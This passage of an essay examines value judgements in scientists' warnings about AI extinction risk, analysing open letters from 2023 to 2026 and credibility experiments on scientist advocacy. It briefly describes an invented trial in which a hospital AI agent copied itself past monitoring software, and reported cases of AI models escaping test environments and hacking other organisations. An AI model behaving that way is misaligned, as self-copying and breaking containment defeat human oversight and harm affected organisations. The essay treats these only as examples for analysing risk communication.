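Asking language models does not solve the problem either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from a large survey of AI experts. The researchers warn that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts. The models' 10% figure therefore cannot be used to check the experts' estimates.

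Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He objected that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that the view needs a satisfactory theory of probability and looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws without giving a probability for them.

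An invented example shows how Rudner's objection applies to AI. A researcher thinks extinction requires three things: companies build AI more capable than people (probability 0.5), the AI turns against them (0.4 if it is built), and nobody manages to stop it (0.5 if it does). Multiplying the three probabilities gives 10%. She has no data for any of them and would have been equally comfortable with figures 0.1 higher or lower. Adding 0.1 to each gives 18%, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives about 5%. She has to decide which figure to publish and whether to spend another month improving it. Both decisions may depend on how much she fears overstating the risk and how much she fears understating it.

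If a researcher publishes 18% to be on the safe side, a minister who is also cautious will apply a low threshold to a figure that already has caution built in, and so count the same fear twice without knowing it. A weaker form of Jeffrey's advice therefore still holds. The researcher should publish the range and her reasons for it, and try to keep her attitude to risk out of both.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with Rudner's critics about his original argument but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments. She bases this on the form in which advisers must communicate their results and on the difference between private and public decisions. The AI case partly supports her view, because a researcher may be unsure in ways that a single percentage can't express, while a minister who has asked how worried to be will expect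 a definite answer.

### Values as a standard of evidence

Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that moral values belong in science, but only in certain roles. They have a direct role when they are the reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to experiment on people without their consent. They have an indirect role when they help determine how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Douglas allows values a direct role in choosing projects and ruling out unethical methods, but only an indirect role in judging what is true, because wanting something to be true is not evidence for it.

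Her main example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats different doses of it for two years, alongside a control group, and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Classifying the doubtful slides as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may cause needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy may leave people exposed. Douglas later reports in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that an industry-sponsored re-examination helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. So values can influence how scientists classify the raw data, before anyone estimates a probability or accepts a hypothesis.

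Tests of AI agents produce similar doubtful cases. Suppose that in the invented hospital trials, the agent copied itself completely in 14 of 200 trials and partially in another six. Researchers who count the partial copies as escapes will report a rate of 10% rather than 7%. Another laboratory could read the logs and disagree, as the later pathologists did with the slides.

Claims about extinction risk can't be checked by re-examining slides. One researcher may require little evidence before warning of the danger because missing it would be so terrible. Douglas accepts this indirect use of values. A second may believe in the danger because he dislikes AI companies, and a third may dismiss it because he hopes AI will cure a disease. Both would be giving values a direct role in deciding what to believe, which Douglas forbids. But all three might cite the same theoretical arguments, so an outsider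 could hardly tell which role values had played. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but here scientists can apply it mainly to their own reasoning.

Douglas gives a good reason not to leave all thought of consequences to policymakers. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, several physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe found the probability to be infinitesimally small. Hardly anyone outside the Los Alamos laboratory could have thought of the danger, let alone ruled it out. Similarly, the people who build AI systems may be the only ones able to notice how a new system could fail. The example supports a duty to look for dangers and report them, but it doesn't show that Bethe would have been the right person to decide what probability was acceptable. He could also base his calculations on established physics, while AI researchers have no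 comparable theory.

### Hedged claims

Betz agrees that a scientist who gives a plain answer to an uncertain question must make value judgements, but he denies that scientists have to give plain answers. They can report a range, say that something is possible or that nobody has refuted it, or state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it. In the dioxin case, they could analyse the data under each reading of the slides and publish all the results. The testers of the hospital agent could likewise report 14 complete copies and six partial ones, and let the hospital decide which to count.

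Douglas replies that a statement of uncertainty can itself be mistaken, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening the claim until it is as secure as facts everyone already relies on, such as that plutonium is toxic. Someone could still doubt it, but no policymaker needs to worry about doubt of that kind.

He bases his model on the guidance that the United Nations' climate panel gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution, and specifies what form a statement should take for each. Extinction from AI would probably fall near the bottom of that scale, where scientists following the guidance would report that they understand the matter poorly and give no figure.

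I think Betz has shown that a neutral statement about extinction is possible. "Nothing we know rules out that AI will kill everyone" is close to certain, but scientists could say the same of many remote dangers, so it gives a minister little help in deciding which of them to spend money on. A scientist who insists on near-certainty before saying anything stronger has also chosen to avoid overstating dangers at the risk of understating them, because a danger that is merely likely will never get more than a weak statement.

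Conditional claims are more useful. *Extinction Risks from AI* assumes AI agents that can pursue a goal with unlimited power, takes no position on whether such agents are realistic, and considers what kind of model could test the argument that they would be fatal. This is close to what Betz recommends. A signatory could do the same in public by saying, "If companies build systems they cannot switch off, the following could happen", and admitting that experts disagree about whether that condition will be met.

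Betz leaves aside a problem with the words themselves. Some terms both describe and evaluate, such as "dangerous technology", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even "risk" is ambiguous. According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), it can mean an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, or its probability multiplied by the harm, and the last requires somebody to measure the harm. "Extinction" is fairly neutral, but the survey question later put to the 241 language models also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and people with different political views will disagree about what is severe.

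Forecasts of when "artificial general intelligence" will arrive have a similar problem. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of the term often contain unstated assumptions about what is socially valuable. Authors can reduce the problem by defining their terms, but a one-sentence statement leaves little room for definitions.

### The duty to speak and the duty to hold back

Even when a researcher has described a danger as fairly as possible, scholars disagree about whether the researcher should also take a position on policy. The environmental scholars Michael Nelson and John Vucetich argue that scientists must speak because they are also citizens. The fisheries scientist Robert Lackey thinks that scientists should keep their policy preferences out of scientific advice. The two positions are compatible if a scientist can speak as a citizen at some times and advise as a scientist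 at others, but audiences may not notice the difference. One of the climate scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed recalled that somebody had got into trouble for speaking as a citizen when listeners thought they were hearing a scientist. The same confusion could arise with AI, because journalists usually interview computer scientists about extinction for their expertise.

Citizenship also doesn't give AI researchers a special duty to speak out, since plumbers are citizens too and nobody thinks they must sign letters about AI. If researchers have such a duty, it must come from something that sets them apart. Some of the climate scientists pointed to their knowledge of a coming harm, and others to the public money that had paid for their research. Knowledge of a danger supports a duty to warn people about it. One interviewee thought the duty stopped there, and that scientists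 should give the public talk and then let people make up their own minds and vote.

I would extend the duty slightly, to cover remedies that a researcher understands better than others do. Someone who knows that a proposed safety test would miss most escapes should say so, even if this damages a bill in parliament. This falls well short of a duty to demand a ban, which raises questions on which the researcher may know no more than a layperson.

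Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, claims that more science can deepen a conflict over values, whereas those who favour holding back sometimes hope that better research will settle the argument without relying on anyone's preferences. In the invented hospital trials, for example, opponents of the agent could quote the 14 copies, and supporters could quote the nine that the monitoring software caught. Each further study would give both sides more to quote, and they could argue for years without mentioning that they disagree about how much danger patients should bear.

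Messling and colleagues describe a mistake that makes such quarrels worse. When a scientist's findings don't change policy, the scientist concludes that policymakers didn't understand them, although the policymakers may have understood and preferred something else. An AI researcher whose warnings go unheeded could make the same mistake and keep explaining the danger to people who have already decided to accept it. But Sarewitz's claim should not discourage research on narrow questions. More trials would show how often the monitoring software fails, and both sides would then have to base their arguments on the same failure rate.

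### What follows if neutrality is impossible

Even if every warning involves some value judgement, warnings and demands for prohibition differ in how many value judgements they require and how widely people share them. Similarly, some measurements are much more accurate than others, though none is perfect. An advocate therefore cannot conclude from the value judgements in warnings that the two are equally political and that scientists may as well demand prohibition.

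Under the threshold formula, a researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 5% and thinks it right to warn is committed to the view that a missed danger would be more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably agree, although critics who think such warnings distract from the harm AI already does might not. If the same researcher demands a prohibition, a false alarm would do far more harm, because people would lose every medicine and job that the forbidden systems would have provided. The researcher must also take a side on regulators' powers and on rival countries. The demand may still be right, but someone could reasonably reject it while accepting both the 5% estimate and the ratio of 19.

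Scientists can also disclose a value judgement they cannot avoid. Brown could say, "I think the probability is about 5%, and I would warn of anything this bad above 1%." Jones could then dispute the 1% without calling Brown a bad scientist, and a listener who would warn only above 20% could still use the 5%.

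## What AI risk statements describe and what they demand

People who sign open letters can rarely state a threshold, as Brown could, because somebody else usually wrote the text. Five texts published between March 2023 and November 2026 differ greatly in what their signatories had to endorse. The four-step scale (descriptive, evaluative, directional, specific) helps separate what the signatories claim to know from what they want done.

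### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the earliest of the five statements, calls for a pause. It opens by claiming that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race", and that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems they are building. "Profound" and "out-of-control" are evaluative, but the last claim is descriptive, and researchers could test it on any given system.

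The drafters cite twelve works for the claim about risk. These range from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that escape human control. Two are books by signatories, one by Stuart Russell and one by the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The letter itself contains no estimate of how likely any of the dangers is.

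Four questions follow, such as whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". They are not demands, but every reader knows what answer the drafters expect. The questions usefully bring values into the open, as does the directive after them that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". That is a view about democracy, and holding it requires no knowledge of neural networks. The signatories also state the premise that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the companies.

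"Pause Giant AI Experiments" calls on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies do not quickly agree. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

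The standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt comes from criminal trials, where it describes how sure a jury must be. The drafters claim "ample legal precedent" for it and cite principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". But those principles limit how large a risk may be without specifying how sure anyone must be of its size. Engineers might prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and that risk might still be unreasonable.

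The letter also lists seven things that AI governance should include "at a minimum", among them new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, and watermarks on AI-generated material. Most of these fall between directional and specific. "Liability for AI-caused harm" names a legal instrument, for example, but a legislator would still have to decide whether the developer or the user pays, and whether the victim must prove carelessness.

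By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent" and that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch. A signature on a long letter is therefore weak evidence that the signatory supports any particular clause.

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* mostly avoids that problem because it is only 22 words long. None of its clauses is purely descriptive, though people often treat it as a bare warning.

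The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence, and someone who says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority still seems to grant that there is such a risk. Signatories therefore accept that the risk exists, although the statement neither asserts this nor gives evidence for it.

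The sentence also places the danger "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "Alongside" might mean that AI deserves as much attention as those two, or only that it belongs on the same list. Either way, the comparison is persuasive. Pandemics have killed millions of people and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, so a reader may suppose that the same kind of evidence exists for AI.

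Finally, the signatories say that reducing the risk "should be a global priority". This claim is evaluative on the four-step scale, but it is close to directional because "mitigating" already points towards action. It isn't directional because it doesn't require anyone in particular to act. A finance minister, for example, could agree with the whole statement without committing any money.

Most people already accept that extinction would be bad. The signatories don't say how they would weigh a small chance of it against hunger or the harm that AI already does, but a claim about priorities depends on that comparison.

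### What a purely descriptive version would need

A version with no "should" and no ranking might read, "There is a 5% probability that AI systems will kill every human being before 2100 if governments pass no new laws to prevent it." The 5% figure is invented. This version is much harder to sign, because each part of it needs support that the original does not need.

The time span changes how large the danger sounds. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% in every year, it would be about 1% over ten years and 7.4% (1 − 0.999⁷⁷) over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. Two scientists who agree about the danger would therefore leave their listeners with different impressions if one reported the ten-year figure and the other reported the longer one.

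The definition is just as important. "Kill every human being" leaves out a catastrophe with a few thousand survivors, or a future in which everybody lives but machines make all the decisions. Writers must also decide which deaths to attribute to AI. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, the deaths would belong under both AI and pandemics, and anyone comparing the two risks might count them twice. To restore the comparison in the original, writers would need figures for pandemics and nuclear war that use the same dates and definition of extinction.

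A forecast also depends on what forecasters assume about laws. If they expect people to heed the warning and governments to act, their estimate may be low for that reason. Unless they state this assumption, a reader cannot tell whether 5% is the risk with or without efforts to prevent it.

The hardest thing to supply is a method that produces the 5%. The statement could report a poll, as in this invented example: "Of 300 AI researchers who answered our questions in May 2023, half put the probability at 5% or higher." Anyone with the data could check that result, but it describes researchers' estimates rather than AI itself. A poll would also have suited one of the Center for AI Safety's aims better than the sentence it published. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, and a poll, unlike a list of signatures, also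 shows how many people did not agree.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three possible sources for such an estimate. Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Scientists can sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists for AI. The remaining source is forecasters' judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is not enough on its own to justify a government restricting people's freedom.

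One might answer that some forecasters have excellent records. Unfortunately, a record made up mostly of ordinary events says little about a forecaster's skill with very rare ones. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the error adds an average penalty of

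(f − p)²

A forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 50% loses 0.01 from their score. One who says 1% when the true probability is 0.01%, a hundredfold exaggeration, loses only about 0.0001. It would take roughly a hundred such exaggerations to lose as much as the first forecaster did. A person could be among the best forecasters in the world and still be very wrong about the probability of catastrophes.

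The forecasts also disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Someone who would warn of any danger above 1% would therefore have reason to issue a warning if they accepted the specialists' figure, but not if they accepted the superforecasters'.

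The blogger Scott Alexander had already answered objections of this kind in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argued that people constantly have to make decisions about events that have never happened, and that numbers express beliefs more clearly than words do. "Unlikely" may mean 20% to the speaker and one in a million to the listener. Another reply is that a government cannot avoid the question by refusing to name a figure, because doing nothing treats the probability as too low to justify action.

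These replies are good reasons for a researcher to say "my own guess is 5%", but they don't turn the guess into a measurement, and a purely descriptive statement about extinction would need one. The objection also applies to people who are confident that the risk is negligible, since "almost zero" is an estimate too. It applies to the signatories of May 2023 as well, even though their statement gave no number. Nobody can sensibly rank a danger with nuclear war without a rough idea of how probable it is, so they were relying on estimates they did not have to show.

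### A prohibition, a containment body and a charge against a company

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 reverses the pattern, with a firm demand and hardly any warning. Its introduction makes one easily checked claim, that many leading companies have said they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. It then lists possible harms, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. The statement says the companies' goal "has raised concerns" about these harms, but it does not assert that any of them will happen or say how likely they are, so a person could sign it without holding any view on the probability of extinction.

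The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". These conditions rest on two value premises, that superintelligence should be forbidden until somebody shows it to be safe and that even a safe version would need the public's consent. The organisers accuse companies of proceeding without that consent in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

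If a legislature adopted the condition about consensus, scientists' findings on safety would partly determine whether the prohibition continued, and would attract the same political pressure as findings under the US Clean Air Act. The statement does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree.

Sympathetic readers have taken the call to be milder than its wording. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz understood it roughly as a principle that nobody may take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under present conditions. He thought this principle could be established without asking for any particular policy in the short term. His reading, like Russell's, makes the demand closer to directional. But a listener who has only the statement to go by will probably take "prohibition" literally.

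*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published that October, had an advantage over earlier statements because the danger it describes had already occurred. It begins with companies' own disclosures that AI models had got out of poorly secured test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists the cases: OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, a Meta model hacked one company, and Google's Gemini hacked three.

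The signatories then say the incidents may have happened because developers cannot yet make models behave predictably, or because of "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". They think both problems need work, which concedes a good deal to Yann LeCun, who did not sign and mainly blames engineering failures. Apart from the evaluative word "irresponsible", the passage reads like a normal scientific discussion of an accident.

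Their forecast is less careful. They write that without immediate changes such incidents "will continue to occur", and that future ones "will be far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. This is a descriptive claim that events could prove wrong, but it gives no date, probability or measure of damage. They also write "will" where the incidents so far better support "may".

The letter ends with three specific recommendations. Organisations that build or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, starting by "airgapping" the models, or disconnecting them from the internet. An international body should set standards for less drastic containment and keep a record of failures. Organisations must report failures to this body, which would eventually make them public. The signatories give the public good, learning and accountability as their reasons, so readers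 can see which values are behind the recommendations.

Much of the public will have seen a stronger demand than the one the scientists signed. In the Reuters headline, researchers call for a body "to enforce safety standards", and the title of Riehl (2026) is *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. The signatories used neither "enforce" nor "regulator". The body they proposed would write standards and keep records, and they did not ask for it to have power to punish anyone. Reuters also reports them as arguing that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. That is a fair inference from their view that organisations "must" report failures, but they did not write it. If such a letter reduces trust in scientists, some of the loss may be due to headlines.

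In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is more about the company than about AI. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself "could concentrate power and escape human control", yet is racing to build it first. They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. Readers can check the claim about pledges by comparing old ones with new ones. The claims that the regulation is "self-serving" and that the company uses its reputation for safety to "court investors" are harder to establish because they are about motives.

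The danger appears in the statement only as something Anthropic has warned about, so people could sign without believing in it. That may explain how Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress, and the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, could both sign. Calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" is a value judgement, and the signatories do not define "safe". Readers who think somebody will build self-improving AI anyway might want a company that worries about it to build it first. The signatories reject that view but do not argue against it.

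They conclude that "we must reject" what they call the company's reckless attempt to amass power. This demand is directional, since even an investor could not tell from it whether to refuse its shares.

The table places the main clauses of all five texts on the scale. The entries are the signatories' claims.

| Statement | Descriptive | Evaluative | Directional | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nobody can reliably control the newest systems | The risks are "profound" | Build powerful systems only when confident of good effects | Six-month pause, or else a government moratorium |
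| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None (presupposes that the risk exists) | Reducing the risk is a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | None | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Companies aim to build it in the coming decade | None (reports other people's concerns) | None | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Models escaped from tests, and worse will follow | Companies' security lapses may be "irresponsible" | More research on safety and containment | Airgapping, an international body, compulsory reports |
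| Statement on Anthropic, November 2026 | The company warns of self-improving AI but races to build it | It is "not a safe AI company" | Reject its attempt to amass power | None |

### Which demands the signatories' expertise supports

A scientist's expertise can support a specific demand more securely than a vague one. The recommendation to airgap models is among the most specific in the five texts, and it is also the one the signatories are best qualified to make. Computer scientists know whether a test environment leaks and what disconnecting it would prevent. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Riehl that "as scientists, we thought that the current situation" was a concern, and that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and security. But a model without internet access is less useful, and expertise alone doesn't settle how much usefulness to give up. The signatories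 acknowledge this when they ask for standards that would allow more access later.

Setting up their international body would take other kinds of knowledge. Someone would have to persuade rival governments to join, decide who pays, and find a legal way to make companies reveal embarrassing failures. The signatories want the founders to consult governments and "a wide range of both AI and cybersecurity experts", but they do not mention international lawyers or diplomats. Some signatories, such as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, do know about institutions. Canada's government was also already considering something similar. According to Riehl, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a "technology stability board" that would collect incident reports and also regulate the testing and release of models. That suggests the idea is politically possible, but four hundred computer scientists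 could not have shown this from their own research.

The pause letter mixes the two kinds of demand more thoroughly. AI researchers could judge whether six months was long enough to write safety protocols, and perhaps whether outsiders could detect a forbidden training run. They had no special knowledge of whether a moratorium would survive in court or whether China would observe one. The letter cites human cloning, changes to inherited human genes, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics as evidence that pauses can work. Historians are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether society "hit pause" on each of these and whether AI is similar. Eugenics is a particularly poor example, since several governments sterilised people for decades before they stopped.

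The extinction statement demands much less, but it too goes beyond AI. Ranking AI risk beside pandemics and nuclear war requires some knowledge of all three. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the people best placed to judge the comparison are in the second group. They include Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies the effects of nuclear war. The labels encourage readers to give most weight to the AI scientists, although half of the comparison lies outside their field. The AI scientists include Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who are also the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and readers might want to know about such commercial interests before they ask whether a signatory is a scientist.

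The mismatch is easier to see in the superintelligence statement. Its signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, so hardly anyone would mistake them for a scientific panel. AI researchers can say whether a method of controlling superintelligence is likely to work, but they are no more entitled than a bishop to say that building it should require the public's agreement.

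Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) is the statement that depends least on computer science. Its claims about lobbying and corporate promises are within the expertise of signatories such as the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on contracts. Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, also signed. They may be right about Anthropic, but their medals are not evidence that they are. The statement's subtitle nevertheless lists "Scientists" first when describing the coalition.

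Organisers could let signatories mark the clauses on which they speak as experts. Hadfield, who signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the containment letter, could have marked the clauses on new regulators and the international body, while a security researcher could have marked the one on the airgap. Readers would then know which demands had expert support, and a computer scientist who was wrong about diplomacy would lose less credibility in their own field.

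## Experiments on scientists who recommend policies or join protests

To test whether making a demand reduces a scientist's credibility, researchers show people an invented scientist, vary what the scientist recommends or does, and compare the credibility ratings. The best-known experiments concern climate change, health and severe weather, so they bear on AI only by analogy.

### Recommending a policy

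John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the most cited of these experiments in summer 2014 and published it in 2017. They questioned 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Participants read a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), lists six versions of the post, each with a different message from Wilson: he reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, supported limits on carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, or supported building more nuclear plants.

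Wilson's credibility fell only when he backed nuclear power. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, which covered the results before publication, described that fall as slight. None of the posts noticeably changed trust in the scientific community. Limiting coal plants is as specific a demand as building new nuclear plants, so Kotcher and colleagues suspected that which policy a scientist backs matters more than whether the scientist advocates at all.

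News accounts differ on how many posts each participant read. IFLScience's *Scientists shouldn’t be too scared of the public when discussing climate change* has participants rating six, but one of Kotcher's co-authors explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust* that each person read only one. The number matters because people who read all six could compare them and mark down the most political, rather than judging a single post only against what they expect of scientists. At one post per person, about 206 people read each version.

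The advocacy in this experiment was mild. Participants considered every post more scientific than political, they never saw the interview, and no opponent answered Wilson. He was an older white man, and the co-author warns that a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to advocate. Conservatives rated him lower than other participants did regardless of which post they read, so not discussing policy would not have closed that gap.

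Beall and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Kotcher's, then varied how controversial the policy was. They gave each of their 2,453 participants an extract from a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson. One version of the influenza article only described the danger. Another added a call for a law requiring hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and a third called for a law requiring every American to have a flu shot each year. Other participants read an article from a similar set about marijuana, severe weather or climate change.

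Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) found errors in their data and published revised figures in *Correction*. Calling for compulsory flu shots lowered Wilson's score by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with only describing the danger. Calling for restrictions on coastal development, the controversial severe-weather policy, raised it by 0.26. The controversial climate policy made almost no difference (−0.01), and the uncontroversial one, tax rebates for solar panels, raised it by 0.30. Neither marijuana policy had a significant effect.

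Controversy alone cannot explain this pattern. Participants rated how controversial the policies were on a five-point scale, giving the compulsory flu shot 3.64, the climate policy 3.51 and the coastal restrictions 3.20, yet the effects on Wilson's credibility ranged from a clear loss to a clear gain. Beall and colleagues suggest that people object to policies that intrude on them personally. Everyone would have to get the flu shot, but few people plan to build a house by the sea. If that is right, an AI researcher could call for a halt to the largest training runs with little loss of credibility, because most people would not feel the halt directly, but might lose more by demanding the withdrawal of a chatbot that people use every day.

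Beall and colleagues also asked what people thought Wilson was trying to do. Recommending any policy made participants more likely to think he wanted to persuade them, but those who thought so did not rate him lower on any of the topics. The call for compulsory flu shots seems to have hurt his ratings because it made him look less interested in informing and serving the public. This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers could not randomly assign beliefs about Wilson's motives. People who already trusted him may have assumed he had better motives.

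Kotcher's and Beall's teams used the same nine ratings, three each for competence, integrity and goodwill, none of which measured impartiality. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues asked about something close to impartiality in a 2021 study of about 900 people in the United States and Germany, which one of the researchers describes in Scientific American. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more inclined to act in society's interest.

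So people do appear to notice when a scientist takes a side, as critics of advocacy claim, but they don't seem to conclude that the scientist is dishonest, as those critics also claim. The loss of perceived objectivity may still be serious, because even a sincere warning is less convincing from someone who seems partisan.

Van Sebille and colleagues tested two of Pielke's roles directly. They took an answer about paved gardens from KlimaatHelpdesk, a Dutch website where experts answer the public's questions about climate, and rewrote it in two versions under the name of an invented professor. The science arbiter version gave only the facts, in 331 words. The 425-word issue advocate version added what the professor believed "as a scientist", told readers to get rid of their garden tiles, and mentioned that he had removed his own. Half the readers of each version saw a bar chart beside the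 text and half saw a stock photograph, making four groups of about 250 people.

The researchers had predicted that the two roles would be equally credible. On a seven-point scale, the professor's average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. When they ignored the pictures and compared all 491 readers of the advocate with all 505 readers of the arbiter, the advocate scored higher (p = 0.005, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about five times in 1,000 if the texts were equally credible). The two results are compatible because pooling doubles the size of each group and leaves only one comparison. In groups of this size, a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a small gap of roughly 0.16 points.

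The advocate gained most on sensitivity and not at all on expertise, competence or trustworthiness. Some of the gain may have come from his more personal text rather than his advocacy. *Narratives of hope and concern* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) tested personal stories and expressions of emotion from a climate scientist on 882 Americans. They did not significantly lower his credibility, and could raise it if the story matched the emotion. Readers may also have liked that the professor had followed his own advice. Van Sebille and colleagues cite research by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues in which climate scientists with a large carbon footprint lost much of their credibility. An AI researcher who calls for a halt while paid by a company that trains the models may have a similar problem.

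The small average gain also varied with people's concern about climate change. Those who worried less rated the advocate relatively lower than the arbiter, and those who worried more rated him relatively higher (p = 0.029 for the difference between the two patterns). Advocacy therefore helped the professor least among the people he most needed to convince, even though the researchers chose his topic, garden tiles, because it is relatively uncontroversial. A demand to prohibit superintelligence could divide an audience much more sharply.

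### Joining a protest

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, distinguish advocacy from activism. Advocates use their expertise to recommend or support solutions, usually through conventional channels. Activists take direct public action, such as a protest or a campaign, that explicitly calls for social or political change. Signing an open letter has elements of both. The signatory recommends something in writing, as Wilson did in his article, but does so by joining an organised campaign, and Thürmer and colleagues mention petitioning alongside marching. The October 2026 letter on containing AI models is closer to advocacy because it came from scientists and recommended technical measures. The superintelligence statement looks more like a campaign because its signatories included religious leaders and politicians.

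In Thürmer and colleagues' first study, 491 Americans each read two profiles of environmental scientists. One scientist wrote articles for the public, gave television interviews and claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". The other belonged to activist groups, attended rallies and wrote to politicians. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 and the other scientist's at 5.65. This gap is 0.15 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. Participants also rated the activist as slightly more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly, and agreed with both scientists about equally.

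The activist in the profile seemed less competent but no less moral, which does not fit the idea that the damage starts with integrity or goodwill and then spreads. People may think that a good scientist stays detached from the political uses of science. But the activist also said that the research was closely aligned with "my personal passions and my politics", so the study cannot separate the effect of that statement from the effect of attending rallies. A computer scientist who signs a letter without saying anything similar might lose less credibility.

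The second study, of 636 Americans, used a more extreme case, in which the activist organised street protests and had recently been arrested while trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or natural gas. The other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. Participants rated the activist's expertise at 5.42 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 6.24, a gap of 0.63 standard deviations. For goodwill, the ratings were 5.07 for the activist and 6.07 for the other scientist. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence in the findings was 6.71 for the activist and 8.15 for the other scientist. Trust in other scientists who worked on the same subject as the activist also fell, from 5.52 to 5.13, or 0.25 standard deviations.

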